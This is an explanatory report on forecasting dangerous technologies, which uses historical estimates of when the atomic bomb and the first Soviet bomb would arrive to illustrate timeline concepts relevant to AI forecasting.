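# Forecasting when catastrophic technologies will arrive, and planning for the uncertainty

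## What a forecast of a dangerous technology has to specify

A forecast of a dangerous technology is an estimate of whether and when a new technology will be able to cause a catastrophe. Physicists, generals and intelligence analysts made such forecasts about the atomic bomb in the 1930s and 1940s, and researchers and company heads now make them about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The bomb is the best documented case because many of the estimates survive in writing and historians know when the forecast events happened.

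An official who reads a forecast of a dangerous technology usually wants to know how much time is left and what must start now. According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, American planners asked "How much time do we have?" after August 1945, and choices about diplomacy, military deployments and demobilisation depended on the answer.

In January 1948, Time magazine reported one answer, from a five-man commission under the lawyer Thomas Finletter that President Truman had appointed to write an air policy. The commission set 1 January 1953 as the date by which the United States should have an air force able to deal with an atomic attack, and called it A-day. It called for 6,869 planes for the Air Force, another 8,100 modern planes in storage before A-day, and $3.9 billion of orders for military aircraft over the next two years. The early orders would also revive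 an aircraft industry that was losing money and could hardly keep a trained workforce together. The commission had allowed five years of lead time, which is the time a protective measure takes from the decision to the point where it works.

### Nuclear terms and dates

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into much lighter nuclei when a neutron strikes it. Each split releases energy and a few new neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Other neutrons escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by atoms without splitting them. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons because escape depends on surface area and fission on volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that loses few enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

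Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that a uranium bomb needs in concentrated form. Isotope separation is hard because the two are chemically identical and differ only slightly in mass. Plutonium avoids this problem because it is a different element, so chemical methods can separate it from uranium. It forms from uranium-238 inside a reactor, a device that runs a chain reaction at a steady rate. The American government explained most of this to the public in the 1945 Smyth Report, whose second chapter is online as the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*.

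Physicists had studied the nucleus closely throughout the 1930s, but the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* still calls fission a "totally unanticipated phenomenon". The last date below, from Fabry (2015), is for a hydrogen device, which gets a significant part of its energy from fusion, the joining of atoms.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find fission in Berlin |
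| 2 December 1942 | First reactor runs in Chicago |
| 16 July 1945 | First test explosion (Trinity); the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki follow in August |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet test |
| 1 November 1952 | First American hydrogen device |

### Possible, how long, and for whom

People who ask "when will there be a bomb?" may be asking whether anyone can build one, how long a committed programme would need, or when a particular country will have one. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

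Whether a technology can be built depends on the laws of nature, so the answer is the same for every country. In the summer of 1940, American physicists could state the problem of building an atomic bomb fairly clearly but did not know whether a chain reaction was achievable. They usually estimated the critical mass of a uranium-235 bomb at between one and a hundred kilograms. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every country at the same time that an atomic bomb could be built.

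How long a committed programme takes depends on engineering and money. By 1945 there were two cases to judge from, an American programme that had taken three and a half years and a German one that had failed. Gordin notes that no country since has done it faster than the Americans. Any such estimate holds only if somebody pays for the programme it describes. In 1940 the physicists thought that a year and $100,000 would show whether uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University, which was doing the experiments, received a contract for $40,000 that November, and the reactor that gave the answer ran in December 1942. Because the work began on less money than the estimate assumed, the delay doesn't clearly show that the estimate was wrong.

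To predict when a particular country will have a bomb, a forecaster also needs to know when the country started, how hard it is pushing, and what it can buy or steal. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes analysts who knew little of this and relied instead on how long the American project had taken. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, comparable to the American one of December 1942. The first American test had come two years and seven months after that reactor, so they calculated that the Soviets could not have a single bomb before January 1950. The Soviet test came four months before that date. The American interval did not reflect the time the Soviets saved through spies, German scientists and, as Steury stresses, knowing for certain from the American example that a bomb would work.

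### Naming the event

A forecast also needs a threshold event, meaning the observable event whose date it predicts. "Having the bomb" will not do. Gordin calls this the problem of specification, and the things that a speaker in the late 1940s might have had in mind make a rough sequence:

1. knowing how a bomb works
2. a working reactor
3. an industry that produces uranium-235 or plutonium in quantity
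4. a first test explosion
5. a stockpile
6. aircraft or other means of getting the bombs to their targets

The steps can be years apart. The Smyth Report compared the gap between a controlled chain reaction and its use as an explosive or a large power source to the gap between discovering fire and manufacturing a steam locomotive. In a bomb, the reaction must not start too soon, and it must then build up extremely fast, or the material flies apart after releasing only a little of its energy. Building a reactor does not solve either problem. Americans estimating when the Soviet Union would have a bomb could sincerely keep saying "five years" partly because they did not all mean the same step.

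Which step matters depends on the catastrophe. The onset of a danger is the moment when the technology can first cause the catastrophe in question, and it need not coincide with the threshold event. A single bomb and a way to deliver it are enough to destroy one city. American planners in 1950 were concerned with a larger attack. The conclusions of the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy paper on containing the Soviet Union, warned of a Soviet capacity for a heavy surprise atomic attack "within the next four or five years" and called for larger American forces to meet it. The full text, in *Forging the Strategy of Containment*, estimates that the Soviet stockpile would grow from 10–20 bombs in mid-1950 to 200 by mid-1954. The Soviet Union already had more than enough bombers, and perhaps 40 to 60% of the bombs sent would reach their targets. With 200 bombs, about 100 would do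 so, enough to "seriously damage this country". The critical date was therefore when the Soviet Union would have its 200th bomb, nearly five years after its first test.

Forecasts of the first bomb and of the stockpile can also go wrong by different amounts. As early as October 1946, the CIA's analysts forecast the two separately, expecting a first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 and a stockpile by 1956. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to the President, put the Soviet stockpile at no more than 50 bombs in 1955, or no more than 20 if the first one came as late as 1953. Less than two years later, the estimate was 200 bombs in 1954. These figures are estimates, not counts of real bombs, but the revision was at least fourfold, while the first test came less than a year before the earliest date in the memorandum.

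The phrase "the first hydrogen bomb" is ambiguous in the same way. The device tested in November 1952 weighed 82 tons, and nobody could have delivered it as a weapon. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the first deliverable one was a 1954 test device, which was much smaller and lighter because it used dry fuel. A forecast of the first hydrogen bomb for 1953 would have been a year late or a year early, depending on which device counts.

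Choosing which event to forecast involves a trade-off between how easily outsiders can observe it and how close it is to the danger itself. A test explosion is comparatively easy to observe from outside (President Truman announced the Soviet one within a month), so a forecast of it is easy to score. A stockpile of 200 bombs is closer to what the planners feared, but they could only infer its size from what they knew of Soviet plants. A sensible forecaster names an event that outsiders can check, then states separately how far the onset is likely to be from that event. With AI, even naming the event is hard, because people use terms such as "artificial general intelligence" differently. This report uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world on the scale of civilisation, and anyone who gives a date for it also needs to state their own test for whether it has arrived.

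### One forecast, read several ways

An invented example, which later sections also use, illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a panel of experts forecasts when a dangerous technology will first be tested successfully, with the day of the forecast as year 0. The panel gives cumulative chances, meaning the chance that a successful test has happened by the end of a given year, and straight lines connect the points.

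| By year | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has happened | 5% | 20% | 45% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

A timeline is a forecast of the time until a threshold event. It is most useful as a set of probabilities over dates, from which each of the usual summary figures can be calculated.

| Term | Meaning | In this forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | The date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened | Year 12 |
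| Most probable date | The single date the forecaster thinks likeliest | None; years 2 to 10 tie |
| 80% interval | The dates between the 10% and 90% points | Years 3 to 40 |
| Earliest plausible date | The date by which the event has a small but stated chance of having happened, 10% unless a source gives another figure | Year 3 |
| Hazard rate | The chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet | 2.5% in the first year, 8.3% in the tenth, 3.3% in the twenty-first |

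The earliest plausible date, when the chance reaches 10%, is year 3, because the chance rises from 5% in year 2 to 20% in year 5, or five percentage points a year. Stating the chance matters. The CIA's 1948 memorandum gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date, but gave no probability for either. A reader who took "remotely" to mean one chance in ten would have prepared quite differently from one who took it to mean one in a thousand.

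The most probable date is a misleading summary of a forecast. In the invented forecast, the chance rises fastest from year 2 to year 10, by five points a year, so no single year stands out, and all of those years come before the median. The peak comes before the median whenever a forecast is skewed, with most of the chance bunched early and a long tail of late dates. In one AI forecast that Forethought's *Broad Timelines* discusses, the peak comes two years before the median, and the forecaster gives the event only a 27% chance of happening by the peak.

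A year's hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in that year divided by the probability that it hasn't happened before then. For the tenth year, that is 5% divided by 60%, or 8.3%. For the twenty-first, it is 1% divided by 30%, or 3.3%. The rate falls because a technology that hasn't appeared after twenty years is probably harder to develop than the panel's more optimistic members believed.

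### What "12 years" leaves out

If the panel's secretary reports all this to a minister as "12 years", the minister may well hear ten to fourteen years. Forethought observes that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as something like three to five. The panel gives the window from year 10 to year 14 a 10% chance, the same chance it gives to the event coming before year 3, or to it coming after year 40 or never. A different panel, with an 80% interval from year 10 to year 14, could have the same median.

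The loss matters when the forecast is compared with a lead time. If a protective measure takes eight years, the figure of "12 years" implies that the minister can wait four years before starting. But the full forecast gives a 35% chance that the event comes within eight years, so the measure may be too late even if work starts tomorrow. Waiting four years raises the chance of being too late to 50%. The minister might then want a hedge, which is effort spent on an outcome that is not the most likely because being unprepared for it would do great harm. An example is a cruder measure that would be ready by year 3. The forecast also gives a 30% chance that the event is more than twenty years away, which would leave enough time for slow work that "12 years" seems to rule out.

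Every forecast of this kind changes over time. A breakthrough is a discovery or method that the forecast did not include and that changes the date. It can make the whole table obsolete, as the discovery of fission would have done to any table made in 1937. A plan may therefore name a warning sign, which is an observation chosen in advance that triggers a change of plan.

The median date moves later even without news. Suppose five years pass and the panel learns only that the technology has not arrived. The 20% chance it had assigned to those years is gone, and half of the remaining 80% falls before year 16, so the new median is 11 years away. After ten such years, the median is year 22.5, which is 12.5 years away. An honest panel would therefore have told the minister "about 12 years" for a decade. From that number alone, the minister could not tell whether the panel was updating its forecast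 or just repeating it. The table of chances, published at the start, would have shown that the date would recede if the technology did not arrive.

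## Estimating whether and when an atomic bomb could be built, 1933 to 1945

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists could already break up light nuclei by firing protons at them, and a proton that hit could release much more energy than it had carried. But almost all of the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. Rutherford's conclusion was right for the methods of 1933, but he mistakenly extended it to methods that nobody had thought of yet.

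In the autumn of 1933, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London, thought of a way to release nuclear energy. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it the way it repels a proton. If some element released two neutrons every time it absorbed one, it could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and persuaded the government to keep it secret. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, he warned officials of a small but real possibility of explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

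The patent was much less impressive than the warning. Szilard did not know of any element that behaved as he needed, and he did not foresee fission. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard was imagining something closer to artificial radioactivity, in which a nucleus absorbs a neutron, becomes unstable and then gives off one or two others. Some of his proposed reactions would have released no energy, and others depended on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons. He described how to carry heat from the reaction to a turbine, but not how to build a bomb. An early draft named uranium and thorium as possible fuels because they are radioactive, but he removed that passage.

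Leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, and Weart agrees that the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind could not have worked. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission that month, and Szilard cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939.

Because of his five years of work, when the news of fission arrived he knew at once to measure whether a splitting uranium nucleus gives off enough neutrons to split others. The work was not a forecast, though, because beforehand he had no way of telling whether a suitable element existed, let alone when somebody would find it.

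### Fermi's 10%

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, on a visit to Princeton. He wanted physicists to keep any work on chain reactions secret from Germany, so he needed to persuade Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University and had also thought of the possibility of a chain reaction. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to pass on the request. A few days later, Rabi told him that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!"

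Rabi did not know why Fermi had said it, so the two of them went to Fermi's office to ask. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by that, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him there was a remote possibility, 10%, that he might die, he would get excited about it.

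According to Szilard, his whole later disagreement with Fermi was already present in this first conversation. Both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking all the necessary precautions. Fermi was using the word as scientists do when they decline to claim more than the evidence supports, and Szilard as a safety engineer might. They could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about secrecy. Szilard recalled that they rarely differed on scientific matters but differed from the start about "principles of action" (quoted in Byers, *Fermi and Szilard*, 2002).

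The figure of 10% rests on Szilard's memory. He told the story on tape years later, when everybody knew that the bomb had worked, and Weart's history of the episode relies on the same recollection. Letters from the time support his account that he and Fermi disagreed. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission in Paris, to suggest that physicists might hold back their results. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy.

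If he remembered it correctly, Fermi was estimating the chance of a chain reaction, without saying when, and a bomb would have required much more than a chain reaction. Part of the uncertainty could be removed quickly and for little money. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. The Columbia physicists then estimated that each fission released about two neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, their estimate made a chain reaction seem only barely possible.

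### Critical mass and the effort of separation

Even physicists who expected a chain reaction could not say whether a bomb was practical. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the cost depended on the critical mass of the uranium multiplied by the effort of separating each kilogram of uranium-235, and both were uncertain. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the estimated cost could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

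In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot's, published an estimate that the critical mass was 44 tons for a bare sphere, or 13 tons inside a reflector, a layer of material that sends some of the escaping neutrons back. Ord describes these as figures for uranium-235, probably by mistake. Weart writes that physicists in 1939 pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium, and that Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French group therefore thought it many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart thinks they were entirely right about that kind of bomb.

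In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a secret paper for the British government about a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235. They thought nobody had taken this possibility seriously (Frisch and Peierls 1940, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). A chain reaction cannot keep going in a block of natural uranium of any size, because the uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons. Mixing the uranium with water to slow the neutrons down could not produce a proper explosion either, because each step of the reaction would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, too long to release much more energy than ordinary high explosive. In nearly pure uranium-235, a chain reaction could run on the fast neutrons released directly by fission, with only a few billionths of a second between steps.

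The calculation of the critical mass is short enough to follow:

1. A nucleus's cross-section is the target area that it effectively presents to a neutron. Frisch and Peierls assumed 10 barns for fission by fast neutrons (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres).
2. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a neutron would then travel 2.6 cm on average before it hit a nucleus.
3. If each fission gives off 2.3 neutrons and none of them scatter, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm.
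4. A sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

So the estimate fell from tons to Frisch and Peierls's "a pound or two" because they assumed fast fission in nearly pure uranium-235. The assumption was sound, but the number was much too small. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Mark Chadwick, 2021) gives the critical mass of a bare sphere as 46 kg, about 77 times their figure. Their main error was using a cross-section of 10 barns, when the correct value is about 1.2. They had argued that almost every collision would cause fission, and they seem to have taken the 10 barns from a Paris measurement that counted collisions of every kind.

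The critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a cross-section about eight times too large makes the estimated mass nearly 600 times too small. Two other simplifications partly cancelled this error by making the estimate larger. Frisch and Peierls ignored scattering, which keeps neutrons in the uranium for longer, and they assumed too low a density.

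The American physicist Merle Tuve had measured fission in natural uranium, and his result implied a different cross-section for uranium-235, about 0.4 barns. The result was already in print in a paper that Frisch and Peierls knew, but they seem to have missed it. If they had put 0.4 barns into their formula, they would have got a critical mass of about nine tonnes, and a bomb would have seemed nearly as hopeless as Perrin's figures had made it look. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed the conflict. He suspected Tuve's value was too low, because the nucleus has a geometrical area of about 1.7 barns, and started new measurements at Liverpool. The true value lay between Tuve's and the one Frisch and Peierls had used.

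Frisch and Peierls were also wrong about how fast uranium-235 could be separated. They proposed using thermal diffusion, in which the lighter isotope collects near the hot wall of a gas-filled tube, and estimated that about 100,000 tubes, each 1.5 metres long, would produce 100 grams a day. Such a plant would need ten days to make the 1 kg they thought suitable for a bomb, but fifteen months to make 46 kg. British researchers soon dropped the method because it did not work with the uranium gas, according to the American Institute of Physics. Frisch and Peierls admitted that they lacked the experience to estimate the cost reliably, but called it "certainly not prohibitive".

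Bohr had taken the opposite view in 1939, saying that it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". He was right that separation needed industry on an enormous scale, and he later joked that the American programme had proved his point. But he underestimated what a country at war would pay for. At its peak the programme employed about 0.2% of the national workforce and took 0.4% of national income, and Ord calculates that its total cost equalled nine days of the American war effort. Frisch and Peierls reached a more useful conclusion than Bohr, even though they had both numbers wrong.

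### The MAUD report and the outcome

The memorandum led the British government to set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to find out whether a bomb was feasible. In July 1941, the committee reported that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but had become convinced that an effective bomb was possible (MAUD Committee, 1941). Its work provides an unusually good test of early estimates because it gave numerical estimates for nearly everything and the Americans built a uranium bomb four years later. The table uses Ord's figures (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

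| | MAUD estimate, 1941 | American outcome, 1945 | Outcome divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | 10 kg of uranium-235 | 64 kg, 80% of it uranium-235 | 5 to 6 |
| Energy released | 3.6 kilotons | about 13 kilotons | about 4 |
| Cost of separation plant | $20 million | at least $870 million | over 40 |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million | about 70 |

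The estimates of mass and energy were good enough for planning. The Hiroshima bomb contained far more uranium than it needed, more than twice the critical mass for its design, which included a reflector. The committee's summary gives the bomb's destructive effect as 1,800 tons of TNT, half of Ord's figure. The two numbers may measure different things, because part of the energy of such a fast explosion turns into heat and doesn't add to the blast.

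The cost estimates were far worse. The Americans paid more than 40 times the estimate for about the same output. The MAUD committee planned a plant that would separate 1 kg of uranium-235 a day, which it thought was enough for three bombs a month (Ord says ten a year). By the end of the war, the Americans were making a little under 1 kg a day, enough for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months. The running cost per kilogram was 12 to 14 times the estimate. The error per bomb was larger because the real bomb used much more uranium than the committee had expected.

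The physicists could calculate a critical mass from a few constants and improve the answer by measuring the constants again, but they had very little evidence on which to base estimates for the plant. The committee's method was gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through very fine gauzes so that the lighter isotope gets through slightly faster. Many stages are needed because each one separates the isotopes only slightly. The £5 million ($20 million) figure matches one that Franz Simon, the Oxford physicist in charge of the separation work, had given in December 1940, before his group completed even a half-scale model of one stage. The members wrote that the process did not look unduly difficult as chemical engineering, but a 20-stage model was still on order at the time of the report.

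### Allied schedules

The MAUD Committee took its date from Imperial Chemical Industries, which consulted an engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers and estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Work on the firing mechanism would take a month or two and could go on at the same time. The date was close to a best case, since it assumed "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character" and the committee warned that any considerable delay in deciding to go ahead would delay the bomb by the same amount.

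In the United States, Vannevar Bush, who directed government war research, had already asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. Earlier in 1941, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton had concentrated on uses of a chain reaction other than a bomb. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* forecast that the earliest of these would be scattering radioactive material over enemy territory, no sooner than 1943. After the MAUD findings reached Bush, he asked a reconstituted committee to assess a bomb's critical mass and destructive power. He did so partly to check the British results, according to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. The new committee also used some British calculations, so its agreement with MAUD is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would have been.

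Compton's new committee, in the National Academy of Sciences (1941) report of 6 November, wrote that "if all possible effort is spent on the program" bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years. It put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kg, a range that came from two interpretations of the available measurements. The committee thought it more probable that the fission cross-section was about 3 barns, in which case the critical mass of a bare sphere would be 26 kg. If the cross-section was instead about 0.5 barns, the critical mass would be 720 kg. A thick reflector would reduce either mass to roughly an eighth. To decide between the two interpretations, physicists needed a sample of separated uranium-235, which did not yet exist.

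A year later Bush asked President Roosevelt to approve full production. According to Wellerstein, Bush expected the programme to cost $400 million and to start producing bombs around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945.

| Forecast | Expected date | Compared with August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Material by end of 1943 | About 19 months too early |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | November 1944 to November 1945 | Range contains the outcome |
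| Bush, late 1942 | End of 1944 or early 1945 | About 6 to 8 months too early |

These dates are surprisingly good, considering how badly the same people estimated costs. The MAUD date looks even better when measured from the decision to build. The report allowed 29 months for a bomb to be ready. The American programme got full priority and its military director, General Leslie Groves, in September 1942, and the uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima 35 months later. This comparison makes the committee's estimate look somewhat better than it was, because researchers had kept working during the fourteen months between the report and September 1942.

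The date forecasts proved more accurate than the cost forecasts in large part because the government paid for the overruns. The programme cost about $1.8 billion, more than four times Bush's estimate. If Congress had limited spending on the separation plants to the $50 to $100 million that the Academy's committee expected, the project would have had no chance of meeting the committee's date.

Bush's date was accurate partly by luck. Wellerstein calls its accuracy "something of a coincidence", because the Americans did not end up making the bomb quite as Bush had planned. The Academy's committee had considered two separation methods definitely adequate, the centrifuge and diffusion through porous barriers. During the war, the Americans abandoned the centrifuge and replaced it with an electromagnetic method developed from a device that Ernest Lawrence's team at Berkeley began building in the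 same month as the Academy's report.

### German and Allied judgements of Germany

In early 1942 the German army's ordnance office, which controlled the country's uranium project, concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed most of the research to civilian bodies. The physics available to the army was not especially discouraging. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) describes an anonymous report to the ordnance office that spring which put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kg. A few months earlier, the American committee had estimated 2 to 100 kg and called for urgent work.

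Two governments had nearly the same estimates of the critical mass but made opposite decisions, so the estimates can't have decided the matter. If a bomb would take "three or four years, with all possible effort", a country that expects a long war and can spare the effort has reason to start at once, but one that expects the war to end sooner can reasonably spend its money elsewhere. The army's forecast was correct in the narrow sense that even the Americans did not have a bomb before Germany surrendered in May 1945. But the army helped make its forecast come true by acting on it, so the outcome doesn't show how long a determined German programme would have taken.

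Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, seems never to have settled on a value for the critical mass, and at different times gave figures from ten kilograms to several tons. When he heard the news of Hiroshima as a prisoner on 6 August 1945, he didn't believe the bomb was atomic because he couldn't imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. Hahn, who was with him, asked why he used to say that 50 kg was needed. The physicist Hans Bethe later took the two-ton figure as evidence that Heisenberg could not have been working on a weapon, since anyone who was would have wanted an accurate value.

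The Allies knew almost none of this, and many of them feared, with some reason, that Germany was ahead. German officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939 and started a project in the war office straight afterwards, months before the American government did anything. The MAUD Committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. It added that its own lines of work "would be likely to suggest themselves to any capable physicist". The committee was judging what Germany was probably doing by what its own members could do.

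The argument established that Germany could have a serious bomb programme, but an early start and a purchase of heavy water did not show how many people were working on it or whether they had chosen a good method. Readers had to guess. Spies might have found out, but Ord finds it surprising how little the British and Americans spied on the German project before the Normandy landings in 1944. Overestimating Germany's progress nevertheless brought the American bomb forward considerably. The American Institute of Physics attributes the funding and staff for fission research to the fear of a German weapon.

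### Parallel routes

Ord's report includes a diagram of everything that an atomic bomb required, arranged so that a reader can see which steps were essential and which had alternatives. In outline, and with some of the smaller steps left out, a country needed all of the following:

- the basic concepts, which were fission and the chain reaction
- a major political commitment
- at least one of two bombs:
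  - a uranium-235 bomb, which required the idea of using fast neutrons, natural uranium, a working method of separation (centrifuge, electromagnetic or gaseous diffusion) and a gun that fires one piece of uranium into another
  - a plutonium bomb, which required the idea of using plutonium, natural uranium, an efficient reactor layout, a working reactor (with graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons), a chemical plant to extract the plutonium and an implosion design that squeezes it with explosives

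The slowest essential step sets the date, but a step that can be done in several ways takes only as long as the fastest of them. To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose that each of several separation methods is equally likely to succeed at any moment between the start of year 2 and the start of year 7, independently of the others.

| Methods tried | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
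|---|---|---|---|
| One | Year 2.5 | Year 4.5 | Year 6.5 |
| Two, either is enough | Year 2.3 | Year 3.5 | Year 5.4 |
| Three, any is enough | Year 2.2 | Year 3.0 | Year 4.7 |
| Two, both required | Year 3.6 | Year 5.5 | Year 6.7 |

Adding methods hardly changes the earliest plausible date, but a second method brings the late end of the forecast forward by more than a year, and a third by most of another year. The 80% interval shrinks from 4 years to 2.5. Very late outcomes become unlikely because every method would have to be slow at once. For a government that needs a weapon before a war ends, this is most of the benefit of funding several methods.

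The Americans paid for nearly every alternative in the diagram. Gaseous diffusion took 26% of the programme's money, the electromagnetic plant 24% and the main plutonium works 20%. When the centrifuge had problems, work on the other methods continued. Late in the war, engineers found that each process was most efficient at a different level of enrichment, so they ran the uranium through several in turn. One of these was a thermal diffusion plant that could not have reached weapons grade by itself.

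The plutonium route also came close to failing. It began with much weaker knowledge than the uranium route, and by 1942 chemists had purified only about two millionths of a gram of plutonium, as Mark Chadwick notes. Scientists then discovered that plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that would start the reaction too early in a gun design. The route remained viable because they had already thought of implosion, which brings the material together faster. If the plutonium route had failed, the uranium bomb would still have been available.

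Ord finds it striking that such different projects finished almost together, with bombs dropped on 6 and 9 August 1945. He attributes this partly to accurate timetabling and partly to funding, which let managers move resources to whichever branch was falling behind, though he allows that it may partly be coincidence. The three-day gap overstates how closely the projects finished, because commanders chose when to use the bombs. The first plutonium device had exploded in the Trinity test three weeks before Hiroshima, but even three weeks is a small difference after three years of work. Moving resources between branches also makes a completion date more reliable, a factor the table above leaves out.

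The German program shows what can happen when a project has fewer alternatives. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out for reactors. The Americans corrected British physicists who had made the same mistake, but nobody corrected the Germans, who then depended on heavy water. The world's main source of heavy water was a single plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged repeatedly. The Germans also used an inefficient layered arrangement of uranium in most of their reactor experiments, and did not try the better lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

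Adding routes to a bomb does not make a step that all of them share more likely to succeed. Both bombs needed natural uranium, scientists and political commitment. Scientists were scarce however much money was available, and the diagram shows no alternative to political commitment. In 1941 the British sent the MAUD report to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, who filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

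## American estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb

After August 1945, the Americans seemed to have an easier forecasting problem than Frisch and Peierls had faced. They knew that a bomb worked and how to build one, and only the Soviet Union seemed able and willing to build the next. Yet nearly every estimate on record put the first Soviet bomb later than its actual test in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, some by more than ten years.

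Most of the forecasts below come from Gordin. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports what leading industrialists told the Interim Committee, a group that advised President Truman on atomic policy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives the committee's conclusion, and Steury gives the British date. If a forecaster gave a number of years, the implied date is that many years after the day he spoke. The CIA changed its estimate several times, so its dates are in a separate table.

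| Date | Forecaster | Event and time allowed | Implied date | Compared with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Walter Carpenter, DuPont | Plutonium works, given the basic plans: at least 4 or 5 years | Mid-1949 to mid-1950, or later | Too late, since the works had to come before the bomb |
| June 1945 | George Bucher, Westinghouse | Electromagnetic separation plant, given German help: at least 3 years | Mid-1948 or later | Not tested, since the first bomb used plutonium |
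| June 1945 | James Rafferty, Union Carbide | Gaseous diffusion plant, without American knowledge: at least 10 years | 1955 or later | Not tested, for the same reason |
| June 1945 | Interim Committee | American lead in production plants: 3 to 10 years | 1948 to 1955 | Range contains the test |
| September 1945 | Groves | Bomb, at a peacetime pace: 7 to 10 years | 1952 to 1955 | 3 to 6 years late |
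| October 1945 | Groves | Another country repeating the American work: 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years late |
| October 1945 | Szilard | Bomb: perhaps 6 years | 1951 | 2 years late |
| November 1945 | Groves | Bomb, built in complete secrecy: 15 to 20 years | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Working out "this atom science": perhaps 2 years | 1947 | 2 years early, if he meant a bomb |
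| 1946 | Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | Atomic weapons: 5 years | 1951 | About 2 years late |
| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory | Bomb: not "for a long time to come" | None | Wrong, but he gave no date to score |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton | Bomb: at least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 to 1970 | About 3 to 20 years late |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | Bomb | January 1951 | 16 months late |

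Each industrialist was talking about a plant like his own. Since one route is enough for a bomb, the committee could learn little from Rafferty's estimate of ten years for gaseous diffusion about when the Soviets could have a plutonium bomb. Carpenter's estimate was the relevant one, because DuPont had built the American plutonium works at Hanford. It had needed help from 10,000 to 15,000 other firms, and he doubted that the Soviets could find enough skilled workers. But he assumed they already had the basic plans, and Soviet agents had collected a good deal of information about the American programme. His estimate of four or five years was closer to the actual date than almost any that better-informed people made later.

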